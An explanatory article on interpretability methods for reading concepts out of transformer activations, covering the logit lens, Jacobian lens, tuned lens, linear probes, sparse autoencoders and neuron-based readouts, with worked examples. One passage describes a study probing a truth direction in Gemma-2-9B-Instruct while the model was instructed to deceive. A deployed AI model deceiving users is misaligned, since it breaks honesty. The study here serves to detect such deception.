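# Analytic and learned methods for reading concepts out of neural network activations

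## What does it mean to read a concept out of an activation?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate steps, each of which produces a long list of numbers called an *activation*. Reading a concept out of an activation means computing a score for how strongly something we can name, such as "spider" or "past tense", is present at that step. The score usually comes from comparing the activation with a *direction*, which is another list of numbers of the same length. Some methods calculate the direction from the network's weights or derivatives, while others fit it to data.

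### From tokens to scores

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 splits the end of "crookedly" into two tokens, "ook" and "edly". A language model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes it through a stack of *layers*. The models in *U-Space* (2026) have 40 to 64 layers.

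At each token position a running vector, the *residual stream*, carries the state from layer to layer. A layer has two parts. Its attention module brings in information from other token positions, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, transforms the vector at a single position. Both parts add their output to the running vector:

activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

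The activation after layer 20 is the token's starting vector plus everything twenty attention modules and twenty MLPs have added to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), singles out this additive structure as a reason transformers are suited to analysis.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives a common version, in which the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. The model then multiplies the result by the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. Dividing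 by overall size can widen or narrow the gaps between logits, but it cannot change the order of the tokens.

Each logit is the *inner product* of a row of W_U and the final, normalised activation, computed by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. The row is a direction, and the logit measures how strongly the activation promotes one token, so the model's output step is already a readout. W_U may not work as well on earlier layers, because their activations may not be in a form that suits it.

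*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives an example of why someone would want to read concepts out of activations. Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A person would get to the answer by thinking of "spider", an *intermediate concept* that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer and can't be seen in the scores for the next token. A network could instead have memorised a direct link from webs and legs to eight. But Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the activations of the middle layers, and when they replaced the spider component with an ant component and let the model continue, its answer changed to "6".

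### Concepts as directions

Scoring a concept with an inner product makes sense only if the network stores that concept along a direction, an assumption called the *linear representation hypothesis*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the form that most later work uses, in which an activation is a sum of *feature* directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

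The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in a network's learned word vectors was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The pattern was inconsistent even then. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

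The strong version of the hypothesis covers every feature that a network uses, and the weak version covers only some. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions rather than one. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone making such a claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data. By this standard, "spider is a direction" is shorthand for a claim about one model, at one layer, over some set of prompts. The choice of feature can greatly change the result, as it did for a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers applied to its activations were 62% to 75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but 99%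 accurate at telling the current player's discs from the opponent's.

The reason directions work in a deep nonlinear network is less settled. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture explains it. W_U and parts of the attention module are linear maps, so whatever passes through them must be in a form that a linear map can pick up. To test this, they trained a small transformer on modular division and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The network still reached about 95% accuracy, but in runs where it had not arranged its numbers in a circle, a linear classifier on the same activations reached only about 20%. However, their theorem assumes features that a linear map can already decode, so it explains the form of those features but not how many of a model's concepts are among them.

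Even when a concept has a direction, we still have to find it. The direction will seldom line up with a single entry of the residual stream, because the architecture doesn't favour those entries. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and have the same model. There are also more concepts than perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks handle this through *superposition*, storing more features than they have dimensions along directions that are only almost perpendicular. They demonstrated this with a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were mostly zero, it stored additional ones at oblique angles, which caused some *interference*, in which one active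 feature makes others look slightly active. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts can arise in other ways.

Interference is easy to see in numbers. Take a residual stream with just two entries, in which the network writes "spider" as (1, 0) and "legs" as (0.6, 0.8). An activation that contains spider at strength 2 and legs at strength 1 is

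2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Using the spider vector as the readout gives 1 × 2.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 2.6, which is too high because the legs vector points partly in the same direction. The readout direction (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to the legs vector, so it gives the correct strength, 1 × 2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2.0. Suppose the network also writes "ant" as (0, 1). No direction in the plane is perpendicular to both "legs" and "ant", so a spider readout must pick up at least one of them. With spider at 2 and ant at 1, the activation is (2, 1), and the previous readout gives 1.25 instead of 2.

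Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, proved that if at most k of m features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store them all and read each one with an inner product, up to a small error. The number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A nonlinear decoder needs only about k log(m/k) dimensions, so an activation may contain information that inner products can't recover.

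The example also shows that the vector a network uses to write a concept, (1, 0), can differ from the best vector for reading it, (1, −0.75). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) treats the two as different kinds of mathematical object. If a matrix A changes the coordinates of the activations, a written vector v becomes Av, while a readout direction w must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same scores. The two are easy to confuse because software stores both as arrays of the same length. A direction that detects "spider" well may not be the right one to add to the activations to steer a model toward spiders.

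### Analytic and learned readouts

An *analytic* readout uses directions computed from the network's weights or derivatives, with no training objective. A *learned* readout uses directions that an algorithm has adjusted until some error, measured on data, is small.

Three of the main methods are *lenses*, which turn an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the final normalisation and W_U directly, as if the remaining layers did nothing. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, first multiplies the activation by a matrix that describes how, on average, small changes at that layer affect the final layer. The tuned lens first applies a correction trained to make the result match the model's final output. The other two methods don't use the vocabulary. A linear probe is a classifier for one chosen concept, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds each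 activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

| Method | Kind | What it needs | What it outputs | Are the concepts chosen in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Analytic | Weights | A score for every token | Yes, by the vocabulary |
| J-lens | Analytic | Weights, derivatives, unlabelled text | A score for every token | Yes, by the vocabulary |
| Tuned lens | Learned | Weights, unlabelled text, the model's final predictions | A score for every token | Yes, by the vocabulary |
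| Linear probe | Learned | Activations with labels | A score for one concept | Yes, by the researcher |
| SAE | Learned | Activations from a large body of unlabelled text | Strengths for a few dictionary entries | No, someone has to name the entries afterwards |

The division between analytic and learned methods is one of degree. The J-lens counts as analytic, yet it depends on text, because Gurnee and colleagues averaged its derivatives over a thousand prompts that resembled the model's training data. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) showed in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that differentiating and fitting would give the same result if activations followed a Gaussian distribution. The average derivative would then equal the matrix that a least-squares regression finds when it predicts later final-layer activations from earlier ones. Real activations aren't exactly Gaussian, so the two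 matrices differ. Saurez and colleagues used a method that fits neither definition neatly, since it involves no derivatives and no training. They ran the model on the word "France", subtracted the average over a set of countries, and used the resulting activation as a France detector.

The distinction still matters because a training objective pulls the directions towards its target. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, and Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the lens tended to show the answer instead of that step.

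### Decodable, used, or sayable

If a readout gives "spider" a high score, the concept may be *decodable*, meaning that someone with the right direction can recover it from the activation. The model may also *use* the concept, meaning that its output would change if the concept did. Or the concept may be one that would *appear in the output*, either in the model's next words or in its reply to a suitable question. Each claim needs its own evidence, and Lee and colleagues complain that the literature on linear representations often conflates decodability with use.

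Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much a feature's weight in a probe can differ from its effect on the model's answers. They studied a linear probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model judged factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used an SAE to break the activations into features, then removed small groups of them. Removing features that weighed heavily in the probe and to which the model's answer was also sensitive flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that weighed heavily only in the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the team chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the features that weighed heavily only in the probe still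 affected the answers, but less. Similarly, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a word's category was linearly decodable in all four models studied, but that in one of them, Qwen3 14B, the same directions had little control over the model's predictions.

A model can also fail to express information that can be decoded from its activations. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another and then asked the reverse. A probe could recover the direction of cause and effect from the activations even though the models' yes-or-no answers did not reflect it.

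Whether a model would say something depends partly on whether the context calls for it. Gurnee and colleagues added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to a model's activations while it was reading a user's message. The model did not say the word until the point in its reply where it reported whether it had detected an implanted thought. They call concepts that a model is ready to say in this way *verbalizable*, and the J-lens is meant to find them. "Spider" in the running example is presumably verbalizable. The model is about to output "8", but it could name the animal if someone asked.

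Whether a model uses a direction from which a concept can be read depends on the task. In another of their experiments, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" had been readable in every case. Continuing the text required information about its language, so the model must have relied on another representation of the language that the swap didn't change. Such an intervention tests a particular direction, so a negative result does not show that the model isn't using the concept.

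The reverse also happens. When the model continued a passage of fixed-width lines, it broke them at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at twenty positions in the prompt.

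## What can be read from the weights alone?

A network's weights stay the same once training ends, so a readout computed from them needs no text or labels. Most of these methods multiply a vector by the unembedding matrix W_U and list the tokens with the highest scores. The vector can be an activation or part of the weights.

### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the logit lens by applying a model's output step before the model had finished:

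logit-lens scores at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(activation after layer ℓ)

The model was a 48-layer version of GPT-2, whose activations hold 1,600 numbers. In the middle layers, the top-scoring tokens were often sensible guesses at the next word. For example, after "model with 175", an early guess was "million". The model's final prediction was a comma, and the actual next word was "billion". The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland".

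Nothing about predicting text forces the lens to work. Each layer could rotate the vector it receives before doing anything else, and the model would make the same predictions while its middle activations turned to gibberish under W_U. The lens assumes that every layer shares the final layer's coordinates. Residual connections make this plausible, because layers add to the running vector instead of replacing it. Leaving normalisation aside,

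final logits = W_U · (activation after layer ℓ) + W_U · (everything later layers add)

The lens keeps the first term and drops the second. Few additions remain near the end of the network, so the error is usually small there. nostalgebraist suggested that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also helps by favouring many small changes over a few big ones.

If this explanation were right, early activations should look like the input, but in GPT-2 they mostly don't. The model uses the same matrix for its starting vectors and its output scores, so an input token that stayed in place would be easy to see. After one layer, though, the scores already looked more like the final output than the input. When the model had to predict "plasma" in the second occurrence of a phrase, the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The model must have carried the word in some form that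 W_U doesn't decode.

How well the assumption holds also depends on the model. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) reports the average KL divergence between the logit lens's predictions and the model's final ones, which is zero when the two distributions match. It was 4.96 for GPT-2 Small and 19.29 for Gemma-3-270M, a small model from Google.

### Labelling parts of the network

Multiplying by W_U can also label parts of a network before any text passes through it. An MLP computes one number for each of its hidden units, or *neurons*, and each neuron adds its own output vector to the residual stream, scaled by that number:

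MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

The vectors v come straight from a weight matrix, so unlike the strengths m, they don't depend on the text. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used W_U · v to give a neuron a ranking of the vocabulary that is the same for every text. Suppose "coffee" scores 0.5 in a neuron's ranking and the neuron fires at strength 2. The neuron then multiplies the logit lens's probability for "coffee" by e^(0.5 × 2), or about 2.7, before the softmax rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.

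To test whether such rankings are meaningful, the researchers asked graduate students to look for patterns covering at least four of the top 30 tokens of randomly chosen output vectors. One vector promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". The students tied 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and spread, so people evidently find some patterns in noise. The relative difference was much larger when only patterns of meaning counted, at 24.9% against 4%.

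The labels describe single neurons and largely disappear when the neurons' outputs are added together. For whole MLP outputs in GPT-2, only 11.8% of tokens were tied to a concept after the researchers set aside punctuation and common function words. Individual labels can still help change what a model does. Geva and colleagues increased the strength of ten neurons and cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half.

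Attention heads have no neurons, but their matrices also connect tokens to tokens. A head takes the vector at an earlier position, multiplies it by a matrix W_V and then by W_O, and adds the result at the current position. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, placed such products between the vocabulary matrices. If the columns of W_E are the tokens' starting vectors, then

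W_U · W_O · W_V · W_E

is a table with a row and a column for every token. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another, so a head that copies words would have large entries on the diagonal. A second table, built from the matrices that decide where the head attends, scores how strongly one token attends to another. Both treat the head's input as a raw starting vector, which is true only in the first layer.

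For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. *Singular value decomposition* gives a shorter summary by breaking a matrix into a sum of steps. Each step takes the inner product of the input with one vector, scales it, and writes the result along a second vector. Multiplying the second vector by W_U shows which tokens the step promotes. Millidge and Black tried this on GPT-2 in a 2022 post titled *The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable*. The decomposition always returns perpendicular vectors, so if the concepts a matrix handles are in superposition, some singular vectors will be blends of several concepts.

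### What counts as perpendicular

The singular vectors also depend on which vectors count as perpendicular, and a model's predictions don't determine that. A change of coordinates can change the angles between the rows of W_U without changing any logit, so the cosine similarity of the rows for "king" and "queen" depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a different inner product for comparing rows of W_U:

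⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the rows, which records how much their entries vary, separately and together, across the vocabulary. A change of coordinates alters Σ in a way that cancels its effect on a and b, so the result stays the same. This method is meant to make concepts perpendicular when they can vary independently, as a word's language and its grammatical gender can.

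In a two-dimensional example, the rows have a variance of 4 in the first entry and 1 in the second, with no correlation. The vectors a = (2, 1) and b = (2, −1) have an ordinary inner product of 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, so they look related. The new inner product divides each term by the variance of that entry, which gives 2 × 2 / 4 − 1 × 1 / 1 = 0.

The same correction converts a readout direction into a direction to add to the activation. Adding b itself would raise b's logit by 5 and a's by 3. Adding Σ⁻¹b = (0.5, −1) instead raises b's logit by 2 and leaves a's unchanged. The correction makes no difference to a logit-lens score, which already pairs a readout direction with an activation. It applies only to the final layer's coordinates. Accounting for how coordinates change between layers requires derivatives.

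### Labelling a feature by what later layers do with it

W_U · v measures a feature's *direct effect*, the part that reaches the output through the residual stream unchanged. Later modules also respond to v in ways that change the logits, and Query Lens counts both effects. Lee, Bang and colleagues designed it for SAE features, each of which has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector's inner product with an activation determines how active the feature is, and the decoder vector is what the feature contributes when active.

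Suppose only two modules remain after the feature's layer. Call their Jacobians J₁ and J₂, the matrices that describe how a small change in each module's input changes its output. Adding a small amount of v changes the final activation in proportion to

(I + J₂)(I + J₁)v = v + J₁v + J₂v + J₂J₁v

The logit lens keeps only the first term. The next two terms are each module's response to v, and the last is the second module's response to the first module's response. Query Lens multiplies the whole sum by W_U to list the tokens that the feature promotes. For the encoder vector, it works backwards to the first layer and lists the tokens that would activate the feature most if they replaced the current token.

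The method uses slightly more than the weights, because the modules are nonlinear and their Jacobians depend on the activations. The researchers computed the Jacobians on about 33,000 tokens of text, but the choice of text made little difference. When they repeated the procedure for GPT-2 Small on three separate samples, 85% of all the tokens listed for an encoder vector, and 89% for a decoder vector, appeared in all three lists.

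For one encoder vector in GPT-2 Small, the logit lens's list included "stuff", "grain", "issance" and "banks", whereas Query Lens gave "Food", "grocery", "famine" and "supermarket". A coherent list can still be wrong, so the researchers compared the lists with the features' behaviour. For the encoder, they counted how many of the tokens that most strongly activated a feature in real sentences appeared in the method's top 25. For the decoder, they forced the feature to be active after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and counted how many of the 25 most promoted tokens the method had listed.

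| Model | Activating tokens found: logit lens | Activating tokens found: Query Lens | Promoted tokens found: logit lens | Promoted tokens found: Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.8% | 39.3% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.7% | 21.8% | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.7% | 14.1% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 1.9% | 21.7% | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens is much better at finding what activates a feature and somewhat better at finding what the feature promotes. Its lists still miss more than five-sixths of the promoted tokens.

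Query Lens's advantage over the logit lens also depends on depth. In a further test on the 26-layer Gemma-3-1B, Query Lens found 4.6% of the promoted tokens at layer 7, while the logit lens found 1.0%. At layer 22 the logit lens found more, 18.3% to 15.6%. Few modules remain to respond at that depth, and the Jacobians vary with context, so including them adds more noise than information. This agrees with the residual-stream argument for why the logit lens works late in the network.

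Lee, Bang and colleagues also suggest that each layer responds to only a small part of a feature's vector, through its own subspace. In GPT-2 Small, which has a 768-dimensional space, they fitted rank-64 maps from features to the responses of later layers. These maps explained 57% of the response energy for held-out features. Maps into the same layer had an average overlap of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for maps into different layers. However, this comparison used the subspaces in which the responses lie, so it is better evidence about where each layer writes than about which part of the feature it responds to.

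### Neurons as ready-made directions

The output vectors of a network's neurons are directions that can be read from its weights without training an SAE. Unlike the entries of the residual stream, neurons can't be mixed by a rotation without changing what the model computes, because the MLP applies its nonlinearity to each one separately.

Researchers nonetheless moved away from neurons because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called *polysemanticity*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually attributed polysemanticity to superposition among the neurons.

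*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and for the writer of the Gospel of John. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. Across the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

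Their result is compatible with the older observation about inputs, but it undermines the conclusion that a neuron's output must be an arbitrary mixture. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which supports the idea that layers share coordinates. But they read the output vectors with the J-lens, so their labels depend on derivatives averaged over text.

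The sign of a neuron's activation matters too. The "John" neuron works through negative activations, so it adds the reverse of its output vector, and the relevant tokens are at the bottom of that vector's ranking. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, therefore counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately, as two *poles*. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

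Those percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how much weight weak activations get. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata counts such extensions as offshoots of a single job. In another case, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Almost any neuron would count as having a single job if offshoots were defined loosely enough.

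Cammarata gives more specific evidence about the cause of polysemanticity. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. When the model was retrained with later architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, Cammarata judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer interpretable. If superposition from a shortage of neurons had caused the polysemanticity, the neurons should have remained hard to interpret after retraining.

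A companion study applies a stricter test by checking whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

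They also found that removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A list of 286,000 neurons would be too long for anyone to read, even if every neuron were correctly labeled. The study did not test Cammarata's 90% figure.

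Readable neurons don't guarantee readable activations. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that networks compress features in the residual stream, where space is scarcer, and not in the neurons. In GPT-2 Small, 36,864 neurons write into a residual stream of 768 entries, which has room for only 768 perpendicular directions. Each neuron's output vector may have a clear meaning, but the inner product of an activation with that vector will also include what many other neurons have written.

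## How does the Jacobian give a readout direction?

The logit lens gives inaccurate readings when the remaining layers would have changed an activation's coordinates before the output step. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, corrects for this by measuring what those layers do.

### From a small change to a score for every token

Adding a small vector δ to the activation h at layer ℓ and token position t changes the final activation at position t. It also changes the final activations at later positions, because attention heads there can copy information from position t. Earlier positions don't change, since attention in a language model only carries information forward.

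If δ is small enough, the shift at a position t′ is close to a linear function of δ:

shift in the final activation at t′ ≈ K(t, t′) · δ

The matrix K(t, t′) is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final activation changes with entry j of h.

K is different for every prompt and every pair of positions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over their prompts, all source positions t, and all target positions t′ from t onwards, which gives one matrix per layer:

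J_ℓ = average of K(t, t′) over prompts, t, and t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's usual output step:

J-lens probabilities = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h))

If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* rearranges the formula to show the readout direction for a single token w. Let u_w be the token's row of W_U, Γ the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's learned gains, and r the overall size of J_ℓ · h. Then

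score for w = ⟨J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w, h⟩ / r

The vector J_ℓᵀ Γ u_w is the *J-lens vector* for w at layer ℓ. The transpose, J_ℓᵀ, maps the token's output direction from the final layer back to layer ℓ. Dividing by r doesn't change the ranking. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-lens vectors as the rows of W_U J_ℓ, which are the same vectors if W_U already includes the gains.

The derivation takes one liberty. A derivative describes the effect of a change, but the lens multiplies J_ℓ by the whole activation. Call the remaining layers f, and approximate them around some reference activation h₀:

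f(h) ≈ f(h₀) + J(h − h₀) = Jh + [f(h₀) − Jh₀]

The J-lens keeps Jh and drops the bracketed term, which is the same for every h, so it is not meant to reproduce the model's output. On Sonnet 4.5, it matched the model's next-token predictions less closely than the logit lens did through most of the network.

### What the average keeps

Suppose activations have two entries, and the rows of W_U are (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. The remaining layers exchange the two entries:

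final activation = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] · h

For h = (1, 0), the logit lens gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. But the remaining layers swap the two coordinates, so the final activation is (0, 1) and the model outputs B. The Jacobian of those layers is the exchange matrix, and multiplying h by it gives (0, 1), so the J-lens ranks B first. B's J-lens vector is (1, 0), the direction at this layer that the remaining layers turn into B.

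These layers are linear, so their Jacobian is the same in every context. In a real model it varies. Suppose that in one context the later layers also add twice the first entry of h to the first entry of the final activation, and that in another context they subtract the same amount:

| | Jacobian | Result for h = (1, 0) | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | [[2, 1], [1, 0]] | (2, 1) | A |
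| Context 2 | [[−2, 1], [1, 0]] | (−2, 1) | B |
| Average | [[0, 1], [1, 0]] | (0, 1) | B |

The Jacobian from context 1 alone would have put A first. In the average, the extra terms cancel and the exchange remains.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts because, they argue, a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with the way that prompt uses the concept. If the prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, strengthening the "spider" concept should make "8" more likely. If it asks what the animal eats, the same change might make "insects" more likely. These effects vary between prompts, whereas a tendency to make the word "spider" more likely could recur in many of them.

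The other effects may not cancel. If 80% of the corpus resembled context 1 and the rest context 2, the extra term would average 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the lens would rank A above B. The lens therefore can't be used to distinguish a general disposition from a use that is common enough in the fitting corpus.

The average can also be unlike every Jacobian that went into it. In the table, neither context has a zero in the top left corner. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, make this point with Jacobians from four open language models, and then work out which directions survive the averaging. For an input direction v of length 1, they show that

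length of J_ℓ v = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

*Magnitude* is the average length of the final-layer response to v, over all contexts and all distances between source and target. *Lag coherence* is the share of that length that remains after averaging the responses over target positions. *Context coherence* is the share of the remaining length that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

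The two-token example has only one target position, so lag coherence doesn't apply. The direction (1, 0) produces the responses (2, 1) and (−2, 1), each about 2.24 long. Their average, (0, 1), has length 1, so the context coherence is 1 / 2.24, or about 0.45. The direction (0, 1) produces (1, 0) in both contexts, so its context coherence is 1. The two directions have equal weight in the average, although the first has more than twice the effect of the second in each context.

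Lag coherence favours information whose effect stays the same from token to token, such as the topic of a document, over information that changes with every word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues think this explains one of the original results. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in the J-lens in the middle of the word "crookedly". A concept that the model represents throughout a task should have a steady effect across positions.

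Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained on sequences generated by three known hidden variables, each on a ring of eight states. One variable stayed put, another moved two states per step, and the third moved four. The theory predicts that the averaged Jacobian should favour the stationary variable, then the slower of the two moving ones. It did so in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. They could also reverse this order by weighting the target positions with a wave instead of equally, which might help in reading fast-changing information such as syntax.

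The evidence from full-sized models is weaker. In all four models, the strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian were more coherent than random ones on held-out text, but the comparison used only one layer of each model. It also tested those directions rather than the J-lens vectors, which are mixtures of them. The weights in each mixture depend on how strongly each direction's effect promotes the vector's token.

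### How to compute it

Training software already includes the main tool, the backward pass. Starting from a single number that the network has computed, one backward pass gives the derivative of that number with respect to every activation in the network. The recipe for one prompt is:

1. Run the model and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Pick one entry i of the final activation and add up its values over all positions.
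3. Run a backward pass from that sum.
4. At each layer, average the resulting derivatives over source positions. This gives row i of that layer's matrix.
5. Repeat for every other entry.

The last step is to average the matrices over all the prompts.

Computing the Jacobian takes one backward pass per entry of the activation, for each prompt. Pythia-2.8B, an open model, has activations with 2,560 entries, so a thousand prompts require the equivalent of 2.56 million backward passes. Software can run many of these passes in parallel, and each one gives results for all the layers. Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, lets users split the prompts between machines and merge the results.

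After that, reading an activation with the lens takes just one more matrix multiplication than the logit lens. Someone interested in only a few tokens can compute their J-lens vectors in advance, and each score is then a single inner product.

Gurnee and colleagues computed the lens from 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but far fewer would have been enough. On Sonnet 4.5, a lens computed from as few as 10 prompts found known intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and more data improved it only modestly. The documentation for *jacobian-lens* describes about 100 prompts as usable.

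Step 2 of the recipe doesn't quite match the definition of J_ℓ. The definition averages over target positions, while the published pseudocode sums over them. Wang and Reid (2026) give the details in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, which they needed to extend the lens to Mamba, a family of recurrent language models. The reference method leaves out the first 16 positions and the last one, averages over the remaining source positions, and doesn't divide by the number of target positions.

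Whether it matters that the targets are summed rather than averaged depends on how one reads the definition. A sequence of 128 tokens has 111 usable positions. The first has 111 targets, counting itself, and the last has one. If the definition weights every pair of positions equally, the sum is 56 times the average, and normalisation removes this constant factor. If it averages over each source's targets first and then over sources, the two matrices differ, because the sum gives more weight to sources early in the sequence. In either case, the sum is more practical to compute because one backward pass covers all the targets.

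### Variants of the recipe

Gurnee and colleagues tried several other versions on Sonnet 4.5. They scored each one on how well it recovered known intermediate concepts and on how much the model's output changed when they removed the directions it found. The differences were mostly small.

The definition refers to the final layer, but the lens used for Sonnet 4.5 stops at the second-to-last. Including the final layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts, perhaps because that layer is specialised for calibrating the next-token prediction. Stopping one layer earlier and taking the mean over prompts together made the lens slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

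Another choice is whether to hold the attention pattern fixed during the backward pass. A change to h can affect later positions by altering what attention heads copy or where they attend. Holding the pattern fixed removes the second effect from the Jacobian, which sometimes gave directions with a larger effect on the model's output.

They also replaced the mean with the median, because a few prompts or positions can have much larger Jacobians than the rest. Filtering out these outliers was another option. The median gave no meaningful improvement, and neither did any of their changes to the text, such as skipping the first few tokens or the positions just before punctuation.

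The most informative variants restrict the target positions. A same-token version counts only the effect on the activation's own position, as the logit lens does, and a future-only version counts only the effect on later positions. Gurnee and colleagues describe their qualitative results as robust to these choices. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda concludes from their measurements that same-token versions are only slightly better than the logit lens and that most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including future tokens.

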